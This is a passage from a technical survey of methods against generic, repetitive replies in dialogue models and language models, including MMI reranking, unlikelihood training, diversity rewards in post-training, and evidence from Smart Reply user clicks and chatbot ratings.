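Recent methods for large language models use the same idea without a reverse model. Running a language model without the message gives an estimate of a text's general probability.

*MITS* (2025) applies the 2016 score, with $\lambda=1$, to reasoning. It scores a chain of reasoning steps by its log-probability given the question minus its log-probability without the question. Steps that would be likely whatever the question add little to the score. The method adds each new step's score to a running total, so it can guide a search while the answer is still incomplete, which MMI-bidi can't do. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Li and colleagues for a similar comparison of single words. It subtracts a prediction made without the most recent part of the text, to favour words that this part makes more likely.

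Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, use the subtraction against dull wording. Before each word, a language model produces a score $z$ for every word in its vocabulary. They calculate one further set of scores, $z_{\text{prior}}$, by running the model with no text except a start symbol. Leaving aside a separate penalty for repeated words, the new score is

$$z+\alpha\,(z-z_{\text{prior}})=(1+\alpha)\left(z-\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,z_{\text{prior}}\right).$$

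The fraction serves as $\lambda$. Since $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the penalty is at most half the full subtraction. The factor $1+\alpha$ also acts like a lower temperature, making the model's choices less random.

The language model in MMI-antiLM takes account of the earlier words in the reply, so it gives "know" a high probability after "I don't". By contrast, the scores of Ding and colleagues stay the same throughout the reply, and they penalise words that are likely at the start of a text rather than stock phrases as such. The researchers tried several substitutes for the start symbol, but none worked best on every task.

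Ding and colleagues compared machine and human wording at about 100,000 points in Wikipedia articles. At each point, they ranked the likely words by their probability under a language model, Qwen3-8B. Common sampling methods chose one of the two highest-ranked words much more often than human writers did. The new scores moved many of these choices to ranks 3 to 12, closer to the human pattern, though the penalty for repeated words probably contributed to this shift. The test used continuations of articles, so it shows that the wording became less predictable, but not whether a chat assistant would give different replies to different messages.

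## Later training objectives and decoding methods

Unlike MMI, most later methods change the model itself, through a new reward, a reweighted loss or a penalty. The methods from before 2020 mostly address the fault reported in 2016, that a model gives the same reply to many messages, while those from 2025 and 2026 mostly address near-identical answers to one message.

### Rewarding turns that are easy to answer

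"I don't know" tends to end a conversation. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, therefore had two copies of a dialogue model talk to each other, and used reinforcement learning to favour turns that kept the conversation going. The reward for a turn $a$ was

$$r=0.25\,r_1+0.25\,r_2+0.5\,r_3.$$

**Ease of answering** ($r_1$) relies on a hand-written list of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". An ordinary sequence-to-sequence model calculates how probable each of them is as an answer to the new turn:

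$$r_1=-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8}\frac{\log p(u_j\mid a)}{n_j}$$

Here $u_j$ is one of the eight replies, and *Teaching Machines to Converse* explains that $n_j$ is the number of words in it. Suppose the dull replies have an average log-probability of −1 per word after "See you later" and −3 after "Why are you asking?" The question then scores 3 and the farewell 1, which gives the question an advantage of 0.5 in the total reward. The score penalises turns that are likely to draw a dull answer, whether or not the turns themselves are dull.

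**New information** ($r_2$) is the negative logarithm of the cosine between the encoder's states for a speaker's last two turns. A cosine of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.11, and a cosine of 0.2 gives 1.61. The formula is undefined when the cosine is zero or negative.

**Coherence** ($r_3$) is the log-probability of the turn given the conversation plus the log-probability of the previous turn given this one, each averaged per word. This is essentially the MMI score with $\lambda=0.5$.

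The researchers first trained the model by maximum likelihood on about 80 million pairs of subtitle lines, then by reinforcement learning with the MMI score as the only reward, and finally on simulated conversations of up to five turns. These conversations started from 800,000 subtitle messages, chosen from 10 million because they were the least likely to draw the reply "I don't know what you are talking about".

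| Measure | Ordinary model | MMI | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns before a dull or repetitive one | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| BLEU | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

The first row is weak evidence because training had discouraged much the same behavior that ended a simulated conversation. A conversation ended when a speaker used one of eight listed dull phrases or repeated over 80% of the words in an earlier turn.

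Human judges found little difference in quality between single replies from the new model and from MMI, preferring the new model 40% of the time and MMI 36%. They more often judged the new model's replies easier to answer (52% to 23%) and usually preferred its five-turn conversations (72% to 12%).

The gain came partly from the model's tendency to ask questions. For example, it answered "What's your full name?" with "What's yours?" It could also get stuck in a loop. In one simulation, the two speakers kept asking each other's name and age in turn, because the second score compares only consecutive turns by the same speaker. Li, Monroe and colleagues acknowledged that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that rewards from people would be better. Developers of chat assistants later used such rewards.

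### Weighting the loss by word frequency

Jiang and colleagues, who blamed generic replies on loss imbalance, multiplied each word's training loss by a weight. In their main version the weight depends on how often the model itself uses the word:

$$w_i=1-\frac{\text{share of word } i}{\text{share of the most common word}}$$

In the ordinary model's replies to one set of held-out messages, the most common token made up 11% of the text, "I" 10%, "'m" 5% and "n't" 3%. Their weights would be 0, 0.09, 0.55 and 0.73, and a rare word's would be close to 1. A final rescaling then makes the weights average 1.

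The ordinary loss is lowest when each word's probability equals its frequency $q_i$ in that context, but the weighted loss is lowest when the probability is proportional to $w_i q_i$. Suppose people continue a sentence with "know" 50% of the time, "care" 30% and "remember" 20%. With weights of 0.4, 1 and 1, the loss is lowest at probabilities of 29%, 43% and 29%. The method therefore deliberately distorts the model's probabilities, much as MMI-antiLM does when it divides out a reply's general probability. However, the weighted loss needs neither a second model nor a long list of candidates.

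If this training were carried to its end, the model would give the most common token a probability of zero for as long as that token remained the most common. Jiang and colleagues got no consistent gains when they trained a model with this loss from scratch, so the results below are for an already trained model that they refined with it.

On subtitles, refining the model with the new loss instead of the ordinary one raised distinct-1 from 0.0361 to 0.0432, distinct-2 from 0.142 to 0.205 and BLEU from 7.61 to 8.03. On Twitter, the new loss raised distinct-2 from 0.177 to 0.242 compared with the ordinary model, but lowered BLEU from 8.77 to 8.33. The human preference for the new loss over the ordinary model, reported in the previous section, comes from this Twitter test. Judges also preferred it, by smaller margins, to two models that pass the message through five attention layers (50.9% to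 42.6% and 43.8% to 38.9%).

Jiang and colleagues used distinct-1 to decide when to stop training, which weakens the comparison of distinct scores because they selected models partly on the score they report. The comparison is also weaker because a confidence penalty they tried, which doesn't use word frequencies, reached a higher distinct-1 on subtitles (0.0548), although its BLEU was only 7.08. This penalty adds the reciprocal of the entropy to the loss and has no strength setting. The main drawback they report is that training with the new loss is less stable.

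Liu, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Less Generic Responses in Neural Conversation Models*, weighted whole replies instead of words. When a message has several replies in the training data, the generic ones count for less. On a large Chinese corpus, this reduced the number of generic replies and raised the share of replies that judges found acceptable.

### Mutual information during training

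Reranking by MMI cannot help if the model never proposes a specific reply. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2018 paper separated informative from diverse replies, made mutual information part of the training objective. Calculating it exactly requires the true probability of each message given the model's reply, which is unknown, so they substitute a reverse model $q$. For any reverse model,

$$I(S;T)\;\ge\;H(S)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log q(S\mid T)\right].$$

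The entropy of the messages, $H(S)$, does not depend on the dialogue model, so replies that let $q$ predict the message better raise a lower bound on the mutual information. With four equally common messages, $H(S)$ is 2 bits. If the model always answers "I don't know", the best $q$ can do is give each message a probability of 1/4, and the bound is zero. If the replies let $q$ give the right message a probability of 1/2, the bound is 1 bit.

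During training, the program samples a reply, scores it with $q$, and makes it more probable if the score is above average. Used alone, this reward could teach a model to copy the message, as it later did in the DialoGPT experiment. Zhang and colleagues combined it with adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell human replies from generated ones while the dialogue model learns to make that harder. Human replies are varied, so this pushes the model's replies towards the same variety.

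The reverse model can also become dull and predict the same message from many replies, so a two-way version of the method trains both models together under the same objectives. The table shows results on 2,000 Reddit messages for models trained on 2 million pairs.

| System | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.85 | 0.040 | 0.153 | 1 |
| MMI-bidi | 1.87 | 0.046 | 0.127 | not given |
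| Adversarial training only | 1.83 | 0.052 | 0.199 | 1.7 |
| With mutual information | 2.04 | 0.050 | 0.205 | 2.5 |
| Two-way version | 1.93 | 0.054 | 0.220 | 3.5 |
| People | | 0.129 | 0.616 | |

Adversarial training alone produced most of the gain in variety, while the mutual information objective mainly raised BLEU. Every system scored far below people on both distinct n-gram scores.

The gains in human evaluation were modest given the extra computation. Seven judges compared replies to each of 600 messages. They found the two-way version more informative than MMI in 51.6% of judgments and about equally relevant. They found it more informative than real human replies in only 38.5% of judgments. MMI is also slow, though, because it searches and reranks 200 candidates for every reply, and the test was limited to 2,000 messages for this reason. Some of the new replies were specific but did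 not make sense. Asked why someone would throw a lighter, the one-way model answered "Though he didn't use a potato."

### Penalising overused replies and words

The most direct way to stop a model from giving the same reply to different messages is to find the replies it overuses and train against them. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, measured the problem by the share of a model's replies that were its single most common reply. This share was around 30% for their ordinary models across technical support chats, telephone conversations and film subtitles, with replies like "I don't know". They counted exact repeats because they knew of no reliable automatic test for whether a reply is generic.

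Their procedure works on a model that has already learned from human conversations:

1. The model replies to a training message.
2. The program calculates what share of the model's recent replies, over about 200 batches of messages, were identical to this one.
3. If the share is above a threshold, such as 1%, a training step makes the reply less probable for this message.
4. An ordinary training step on the human reply follows, at a tenth of the strength, to preserve the model's general ability.

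He and Glass report that this greatly increased the variety of replies to test messages and significantly reduced the share of the most common reply.

Counting exact repeats, like the entropy filter for training data, misses generic replies with unusual wording. Li, Feng and colleagues (2022) point this out in *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation*, and add that counting repeats can push a model towards rare replies that mean nothing. They instead trained a "negative teacher" to produce a generic reply to each message, and trained the dialogue model to move away from the teacher. Their method outperformed the earlier forms of negative training.

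Unlikelihood training, from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, penalises single words. At each step the program lists a set $\mathcal{C}$ of unwanted words and adds a term to the usual loss:

$$-\log p(\text{correct word})-\alpha\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\log\bigl(1-p(c)\bigr)$$

With $\alpha=1$, an unwanted word adds 2.30 to the loss if its probability is 0.9, but only 0.01 if its probability is 0.01. This penalty is gentler than that of He and Glass. In unlikelihood training, the gradient on the word's score has size $p$, so it shrinks as the word becomes less likely. In negative training it has size $1-p$, which grows towards 1, so the method needs the frequency threshold to stop the penalty.

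Welleck and colleagues used the method against repetition within a single text, where a model gets stuck in a loop. One version penalises words that have already appeared in the passage. Another has the model write a continuation, then penalises the word sequences it repeated. On continuations of Wikipedia articles, the share of repeated four-word sequences under beam search fell from 52.3% to 1.3% with both versions combined, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity rose slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. Crowdworkers preferred the new continuations to those of the ordinary model 82% of the time.

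*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the penalty on earlier words because it can make irrelevant words more probable. Under the formulas of Welleck and colleagues, when $\alpha=1$ and the only unwanted word has a probability above 0.5, the training step raises the score of every other word in the vocabulary, including words that make no sense in that context.

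Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, adapted the penalty to dialogue. They compared how often the model and people use each word, and scaled a word's penalty by

$$p_{\text{model}}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}}{p_{\text{human}}}.$$

A word that makes up 10% of the model's output and 7% of human text gets a penalty scale of 0.036, and a word that the model does not overuse gets no penalty. Judges who read whole conversations said they would rather talk to models trained this way than to the ordinary model, at both strengths tested. The method corrects how often the model uses each word overall, so it makes replies to different messages less alike only indirectly. A model could use every word as often as people do and still give similar replies to many messages.

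### Hidden variables

Another approach adds a random choice before the first word. Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2017), in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, and Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017), in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models*, had the model draw a list of random numbers $z$ for each reply. The decoder then writes a reply that depends on both the message and $z$:

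$$p(T\mid S)=\int p(z\mid S)\,p(T\mid S,z)\,dz$$

One value of $z$ might lead to an answer about cooking and another to a refusal. The idea is to settle the content of the reply at the start, whereas ordinary sampling makes many small random choices along the way. The integral is too hard to calculate, so training raises a lower bound on its logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(T\mid S,z)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid S,T)\,\|\,p(z\mid S)\bigr)$$

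During training, a helper network $q$ takes the human reply as input and produces values of $z$ that suit it. The second term keeps these values close to those the model would draw without the reply.

A decoder strong enough to predict most words from the earlier ones can ignore $z$. The second term then drops to zero and the random numbers have no effect. To counter this, Zhao and colleagues also trained $z$ to predict which words the reply contains, regardless of order.

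Hidden variables can make replies to the same message more varied, because a new draw can produce a different reply even with greedy decoding. They do not stop "I don't know" from being a common reply to every message. The adversarial model of Zhang and colleagues also started each reply from random numbers. Its distinct-1 was 0.052, compared with 0.040 for the ordinary model, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the random numbers from the effect of adversarial training.

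### Diverse beam search

Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, left the model unchanged and divided the beam into groups. At each step, a group loses points for choosing a word that an earlier group has already chosen at the same position:

$$\log p(\text{word})-\lambda\times(\text{number of earlier groups that chose it})$$

In the toy model from the first section, "I'm" opens a reply with probability 0.50, "I" with 0.40 and "Nothing" with 0.10. With three groups that each keep one partial reply, and $\lambda=2$, the first group chooses "I'm". For the second, "I'm" scores −0.69 − 2 = −2.69 and "I" scores −0.92, so it chooses "I". For the third, "I'm" scores −2.69, "I" scores −2.92 and "Nothing" scores −2.30, so it chooses "Nothing". The search returns "I'm going home", "I don't know" and "Nothing". An ordinary beam search of size three would return "I'm cooking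 dinner" instead of "Nothing".

In the example, the three openings differ, but the strong penalty has let in a less probable reply. The first group runs an ordinary search, so a program that shows only that group's reply gains nothing from the method. The method varies the candidates for one message, and a reranking method such as MMI then has to choose among them.

### Nucleus sampling, and whether sampling only adds noise

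Suppose a model gives the probabilities below for the first word of a reply to "What are you doing?", and nucleus sampling uses a total of 0.9:

| Word | Probability | Running total | Probability after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.484 |
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.215 |
| I | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.161 |
| Just | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.086 |
| Watching | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.054 |
| All other words | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0 |

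The first four words have a combined probability of 0.88, which is below the threshold, so the program keeps a fifth, bringing the total to 0.93. It divides each kept word's probability by 0.93 and draws a random number between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.75 selects "I", whose range runs from 0.699 to 0.860.

Cutting off the tail matters because it contains nearly all of the vocabulary, including many words that make no sense in this context. If the tail held 7% of the probability at every step, unrestricted sampling would draw from it at least once in about half of all ten-word replies ($1-0.93^{10}\approx 0.52$).

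Nucleus sampling's cutoff can also reinforce stock phrases. If "know" has a probability of 0.92 after "I don't", it is the only word left in the set, so the model always produces "I don't know". Nucleus sampling therefore reduces sameness within a message mainly where the model spreads probability over several words.

In 2016, Li and colleagues objected that sampling adds noise to an inadequate objective. Welleck and colleagues argued similarly in 2019 that changing the decoding method leaves the model's probabilities wrong. Crowdworkers preferred their model trained with unlikelihood, using beam search, to an ordinary model with nucleus sampling 59% of the time, which was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it 83% of the time.

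Li, Roller and colleagues provide a more direct check by sorting words into frequency classes and comparing how often people and models used each class. The most frequent class accounts for 40% of human usage and the rarest class for 10%. F1 measures the overlap between a model's words and those of the human reply.

| Source of replies | Most frequent words | Rarest words | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
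| People | 40.0% | 10.0% | |
| Ordinary model, no sampling | 49.1% | 6.8% | 0.199 |
| Unlikelihood, $\alpha=100$ | 43.0% | 7.1% | 0.190 |
| Unlikelihood, $\alpha=1000$ | 39.9% | 7.3% | 0.174 |
| Nucleus sampling, total 0.5 | 42.5% | 7.2% | 0.160 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 39.4% | 10.1% | 0.141 |

Li, Roller and colleagues stress that sampling lowers F1 more than their penalty does for a similar mix of words. That is a real drawback, although F1 compares each reply with one person's reply, and a second person's reply would lose points too. The strongest setting of the penalty also worsened perplexity, from 11.4 to 14.4.

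In the last row, unrestricted sampling from the ordinary model matched human word frequencies almost exactly, in the rarest class as well as the most frequent one. If maximum likelihood training had badly inflated the probability of common words, sampling would have reproduced the excess. The excess came from always choosing the most probable word. An overall match does not show that the model uses words in the right places, but on this evidence the 2016 objection to the training objective was misplaced, and the problem lay in the search for the single best reply.

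Chat assistants now usually produce answers by sampling. The objection has regained some force because post-training changes the probabilities. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) tested models on puzzles with many correct solutions that a program can check and tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, solved 128 graph-colouring problems correctly on all eight attempts, but produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. On Python problems with several hundred possible solutions each, 512 attempts produced between one and four different solutions.

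### Rewarding variety in post-training

Three methods from 2026 change the reinforcement learning stage so that the model can still give more than one good answer. All three target similarity among replies to the same message.

**Inverse probability scaling.** Sinha and colleagues, who argued that ordinary reward training inevitably collapses onto a few outcomes, divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs. Suppose a model answers a question 16 times, gives correct answer A 12 times and correct answer B 4 times, and earns 1 point for each. Ordinary training gives A three times as much total credit as B. With scaling, each A earns $1/0.75=1.33$ and each B earns $1/0.25=4$, so both answers get a total of 16. In theory the training settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward:

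$$p_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Giving each answer a probability proportional to its reward is only desirable if bad answers get almost no reward. If one good answer has a reward of 1 and 100 poor ones have a reward of 0.1 each, the good answer gets a probability of 9%.

The main test used puzzles in which several hypotheses fit the same data. Compared with standard training, the method raised the share of valid hypotheses that a language model found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for block structures, and from 10% to 61% for genetic interactions. It also found more distinct high-scoring molecules in a drug-design task.

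The correction needs outcomes that a program can count. Two long chat replies are almost never identical, so in a group of 16 each would have a frequency of 1/16. Every reward would then grow by the same factor, leaving their relative sizes unchanged. Applying the correction to conversation would require a way to group replies by meaning. Small groups also give poor estimates of frequency. With four answers per question, the share of causal graphs found was only 18%.

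**Replay.** d'Aliberti and colleagues store the first example of each distinct correct solution a model finds during training. They regularly train the model on all the stored solutions to a problem with equal weight, so a solution found once counts as much as one found a hundred times. Unlike a bonus for rare answers, replay still works after the model stops producing a solution.

They tested replay on a small model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, across five kinds of problem. Compared with a standard method, the main version of replay raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 90% and gave 1.9 times as many effectively different solutions. Several rival methods for preserving variety did well on one kind of problem but helped little on the rest. One, for example, reached 2.9 times the variety of its baseline on meal-planning problems. Replay can keep only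 solutions that the model finds by itself at least once, and, like inverse scaling, it needs a program that can tell solutions apart.

d'Aliberti and colleagues also describe a cheaper option, which is to mix answers from two models, since different models often settle on different solutions. This may work less well for everyday questions, where Parikh found that most models agree on the same favourites.

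**Numbered roles.** *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) comes closest to ordinary chat. Six copies of each request go to the same model, each with an instruction such as "You are role 3". A reply earns a reward for quality and another for its distance from the most similar of the other five replies:

$$d_i=\min_{j\ne i}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2}$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of reply $i$. If two replies both compare time to a river and have a cosine of 0.9, each earns at most 0.05. A reply whose nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.4 earns 0.3.

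Rewarding distance alone would encourage nonsense, so a reply receives the distance reward only if its quality score passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the scores of five replies the original model gave to the same request, starting from the lowest. Further penalties apply to excessive length, switching languages and leaked role labels. Without the language penalty, models sometimes mixed languages, which made their replies look different. In another test, removing the quality reward and its threshold produced the highest variety, but accuracy collapsed when the roles were in use.

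The results below are for Qwen3-8B answering without step-by-step reasoning. Distance is the average difference in meaning between replies to the same request, and accuracy is an average over seven standard tests without roles.

| | Distance on open-ended requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.132 | 62.9% |
| Best rival training method | 0.274 | 66.2% |
| Numbered roles | 0.482 | 73.2% |

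When the model reasoned before answering, the distance on open-ended requests rose to 0.909, but accuracy on school maths problems fell from 90.3% to 83.9%, and the quality score on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. If distance is one minus the cosine similarity, replies to the same request had an average similarity of about 0.09. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median of 0.11 between replies to different requests, so some of the model's replies may have had little to do with the request. When the model proposed future research papers without reasoning first, the distance hardly changed (0.155 to 0.176) and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96.

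In one printed example, the prompt asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced six different books, but four had similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. Some of these books are much less common on such lists than *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

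Without a role number, the model goes back to giving a single standard answer. This protects its accuracy on factual questions, but users then benefit only if the program asks for several replies or assigns them different roles.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025), the paper that introduced typicality bias, proposes a remedy that needs no training. The program asks the model for, say, five jokes and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. It can then show the whole list or draw one joke at random according to the stated probabilities.

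Asking for a list of replies in one call helps because instruction-tuned models can often describe a range of options that they fail to produce when sampled one at a time. When writing a list, the model can also avoid repeating its earlier answers, which it can't do across separate calls. West and Potts saw the same effect with lists of ten random numbers.

Asking a model for several answers with their probabilities is meant to reduce sameness within a message. It makes replies longer, and therefore slower and more expensive, in proportion to the number of answers requested. The model generates the probabilities as text, so they need not match how often people would give each answer. Two users who ask for a joke may also receive much the same list of five, in which case their answers vary only across those five jokes.

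## What users clicked and what judges preferred

Reply suggestions in email and messaging apps provide evidence that word counts and hired judges can't, because real users either send a suggested reply or ignore it. Google released one of the first such features, Smart Reply, in November 2015 in Inbox, an email app from the Gmail team. It offered up to three short replies that a user could send with one tap.

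### "I love you" in the inbox

Smart Reply used a sequence-to-sequence model trained on emails and their answers. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) describes an early prototype that suggested "I love you" to seemingly any email. "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" were very common in the training emails, so the model defaulted to them when it was uncertain. Google Research concluded that the system was "doing exactly what we'd trained it to do", which was to produce likely replies. The product announcement of the same title (Miklós, 2015) reports that "I love you" was still a common suggestion when Google's staff tried the feature at work, until their feedback helped to remove it.

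The engineers divided the probability of each candidate reply by a measure of how probable that reply was in general. This is the same idea as MMI-antiLM, and it favours replies that suit the particular email.

The prototype also offered three versions of one answer, such as "How about tomorrow?", "Wanna get together tomorrow?" and "I suggest we meet tomorrow." Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, describe the remedy:

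1. They collected a few million of the most frequent sentences in users' emails and sorted them into clusters by meaning, such as "thanks" or "cannot make it". They started from 100 hand-made clusters with a few examples each. A program spread the labels to sentences with similar wording and proposed new clusters, and people checked the results.
2. The model ranks only replies from this approved set.
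3. The program goes down the ranking and skips any reply whose cluster it has already used.
4. If the first two suggestions include a clear yes and none of the three is a no, the program replaces the third with the best negative reply. It does the reverse when every suggestion is negative.

One example is the email "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" Before the penalty for common replies, nine of the ten best candidates accepted the invitation, from "Yes, I'll be there." down to "Yes!", and the other asked "What time?" With the penalty, "Yes!" and "What time?" dropped out of the top ten, and all ten candidates were acceptances. The rule about negatives then added a refusal, and the user saw "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." The first two mean the same thing, so the clusters were finer than a reader would make them.

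By 2016 Smart Reply helped write 10% of all replies sent from Inbox on mobile devices. Every day it generated 12,900 different suggestions from 376 clusters. Users sent 32% of those suggestions and used 83% of the clusters. When Kannan and colleagues switched off the diversity step and showed the three highest-scoring replies, the click rate fell by about 7.5% in relative terms. The test removed the clusters and the rule about negatives together, so it can't separate their effects. The paper gives no click figure for the penalty on common replies, so the evidence from users supports the remedy for similar suggestions more than the remedy for common replies such as "I love you".

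Microsoft obtained a similar result with Skype. *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder* (Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi, 2019) started from a system that already removed near-duplicates such as "Thanks!" and "Thanks." and added a hidden variable, like the one in the dialogue models in the previous section. For each message, the new system drew 300 random values of this variable, used each to pick one of 15 candidate replies, and showed the replies picked most often.

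Judges looked at the suggestions for 2,000 test messages. The share of messages with at least two similar suggestions fell from 31.7% to 19.9%, while the rate of unsuitable suggestions barely changed (7.8% to 8.0%). In a two-week test on 10% of users, the click rate rose by 4.7%. Clicks on the second suggestion rose by 10.3% and on the third by 6.7%, while clicks on the first hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with the gain coming from variety, since the new version mostly changed the second and third suggestions.

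### When replies became too specific

The next version of Smart Reply had the opposite fault, favouring long, specific suggestions. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the sequence-to-sequence model with a faster network that scores how well a reply fits an email. In training, the network learns to pick out an email's real reply from a set that includes replies to other emails. Common replies such as "Thanks" often turn up among the wrong options, so the network learns to score them lower.

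The mathematics connects this fault to the 2016 objective. For a network trained in this way, the ideal score for a reply $T$ to a message $S$ is

$$\log p(T\mid S)-\log p(T),$$

plus a term that is the same for every reply. This is the MMI score at its full strength, with $\lambda=1$. Henderson and colleagues corrected it by adding back $\alpha\log p(T)$, with $p(T)$ estimated by a language model, which gives

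$$\log p(T\mid S)-(1-\alpha)\log p(T).$$

Their $\alpha$ therefore corresponds to $1-\lambda$, and they chose its value through experiments on live users. For the email "Did you manage to print the document?", the uncorrected system suggested "It's printed.", "I have printed it." and "Yes, all done." The corrected one suggested "Yes, I did.", "Yes, it's done." and "No, I didn't."

Without the correction, users clicked on suggestions at 67% of the rate for the old sequence-to-sequence system. With the correction, which made the suggestions more generic, the rate rose to 88%. Better training data and a network that also read other parts of the email, such as the subject line, later brought it to 104%. The product's engineers had earlier added a penalty against generic replies. That penalty and the correction both move the system towards a middle value of $\lambda$, and neither is evidence for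 penalising common replies as heavily as possible.

### What a click can show

Users send a suggested reply as their own message, so it succeeds when it matches what they already wanted to say. That is often something ordinary. Kannan and colleagues tested how often common replies would be right regardless of the email. They took emails whose real answer was in the approved set and ranked the whole set by frequency. The real answer was among the top ten 32% of the time, compared with 48% when their model ranked the replies using the email.

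"Sure, I'll be there" is generic by most definitions, but it fully answers an invitation. The same reply from a program in conversation may be useless, because the user wanted the program to contribute something. High click rates for common suggested replies therefore don't show that people enjoy talking to a program that replies that way.

Clicks also don't show what the recipient thinks of the reply. They depend on a suggestion's position, since the first Smart Reply suggestion drew 45% of all clicks and the third only 20%. Users see three suggestions for each email, so the tests measure how much similar suggestions for the same email hurt. Someone who sends "Sounds good!" to forty colleagues may never notice the repetition, and the click rate would not record it.

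These tests are useful because Smart Reply's users were answering their email and nobody told them what to prefer. The judges who favoured MMI in 2016 had been instructed to choose specific replies.

### Ratings of more and less specific chatbots

In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues tested how users rated a chatbot when its replies were more or less specific. The chatbot was a sequence-to-sequence model for a task in which two strangers, each with a short invented profile, get to know each other. More than 100 crowdworkers talked to each of 28 versions for six turns and then rated the conversation, mostly on scales from 1 to 4.

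To control specificity, they scored every word by its rarity. A word that occurs in $c_w$ of the $R$ replies in the dataset gets the score $\log(R/c_w)$, rescaled to run from 0 for the most common word to 1 for the rarest. During beam search the program adds this score, multiplied by a weight, to the word's log-probability. A positive weight favours rare words and a negative weight favours common ones.

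When the user said they were studying law, the chatbot answered "Oh" with a weight of −5 and "That sounds like a lot of fun!" with a weight of 0. With a weight of 3, it added "How long have you been studying?" With a weight of 7, it claimed to have majored in "practising my spiritual full time philosophy test".

| Weight on rare words | Average rarity | Engagingness | Interestingness | Making sense |
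|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.11 | 2.41 | 2.35 | 3.28 |
| −4 | 0.15 | 2.76 | 2.62 | 3.52 |
| 0 | 0.18 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.54 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.41 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 2.39 | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| People | 0.21 | 3.04 | 2.92 | 3.68 |

Engagingness peaked at a weight of 4, where the chatbot's words were about as rare as those in the human conversations of the dataset. The most generic and the most specific versions scored almost equally low. Each rating is uncertain by about 0.1, so the low scores at both ends are clear. The gain of 0.14 from a weight of 0 to a weight of 4 is only slightly larger than that uncertainty.

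The result was stronger when See and colleagues showed other crowdworkers two conversations and asked which chatbot was more interesting. The version with a weight of 4 beat the one with a weight of 0 in 75.5% of comparisons, and the version with a weight of 6 beat it in 84.1%. People who judge only interest thus prefer rarer words than people who rate a whole conversation, where mistakes also count. Models trained on filtered data showed the same trade-off, as people rated them more interesting but less coherent.

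Two other changes mattered at least as much as specificity. One was blocking repetition. With ordinary beam search, 47% of the word pairs in the chatbot's replies had already occurred in its earlier turns, compared with 5% for people. Blocking this repetition raised engagingness from 2.29 to 2.82, almost four times the gain from rarer words. All the versions in the table include this change. The test captured repetition across messages, which a judge of single replies can't see.

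The most engaging chatbot, which scored 2.99, asked a question in about two thirds of its replies. Its words were no rarer than those of the version with a weight of 0. "What music do you like?" is a generic question, but it gives the other person something to talk about. However, people in this task were told to get to know each other, and that many questions might be tiresome in other conversations.

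### A bot with only two replies

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, a Google chatbot trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation, and a way of scoring replies. Judges decide whether a reply makes sense in context and, if it does, whether it is specific to that context. In reply to "I love tennis", "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, while a remark about Roger Federer makes sense and is specific. The overall score is the average of the percentage of replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific.

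GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok", was built to show why asking judges only one question is not enough. Five crowdworkers judged each reply to 1,477 short conversations.

| Source of replies | Makes sense | Specific | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenericBot | 70% | 0% | 35% |
| DialoGPT | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| People | 94% | 69% | 82% |

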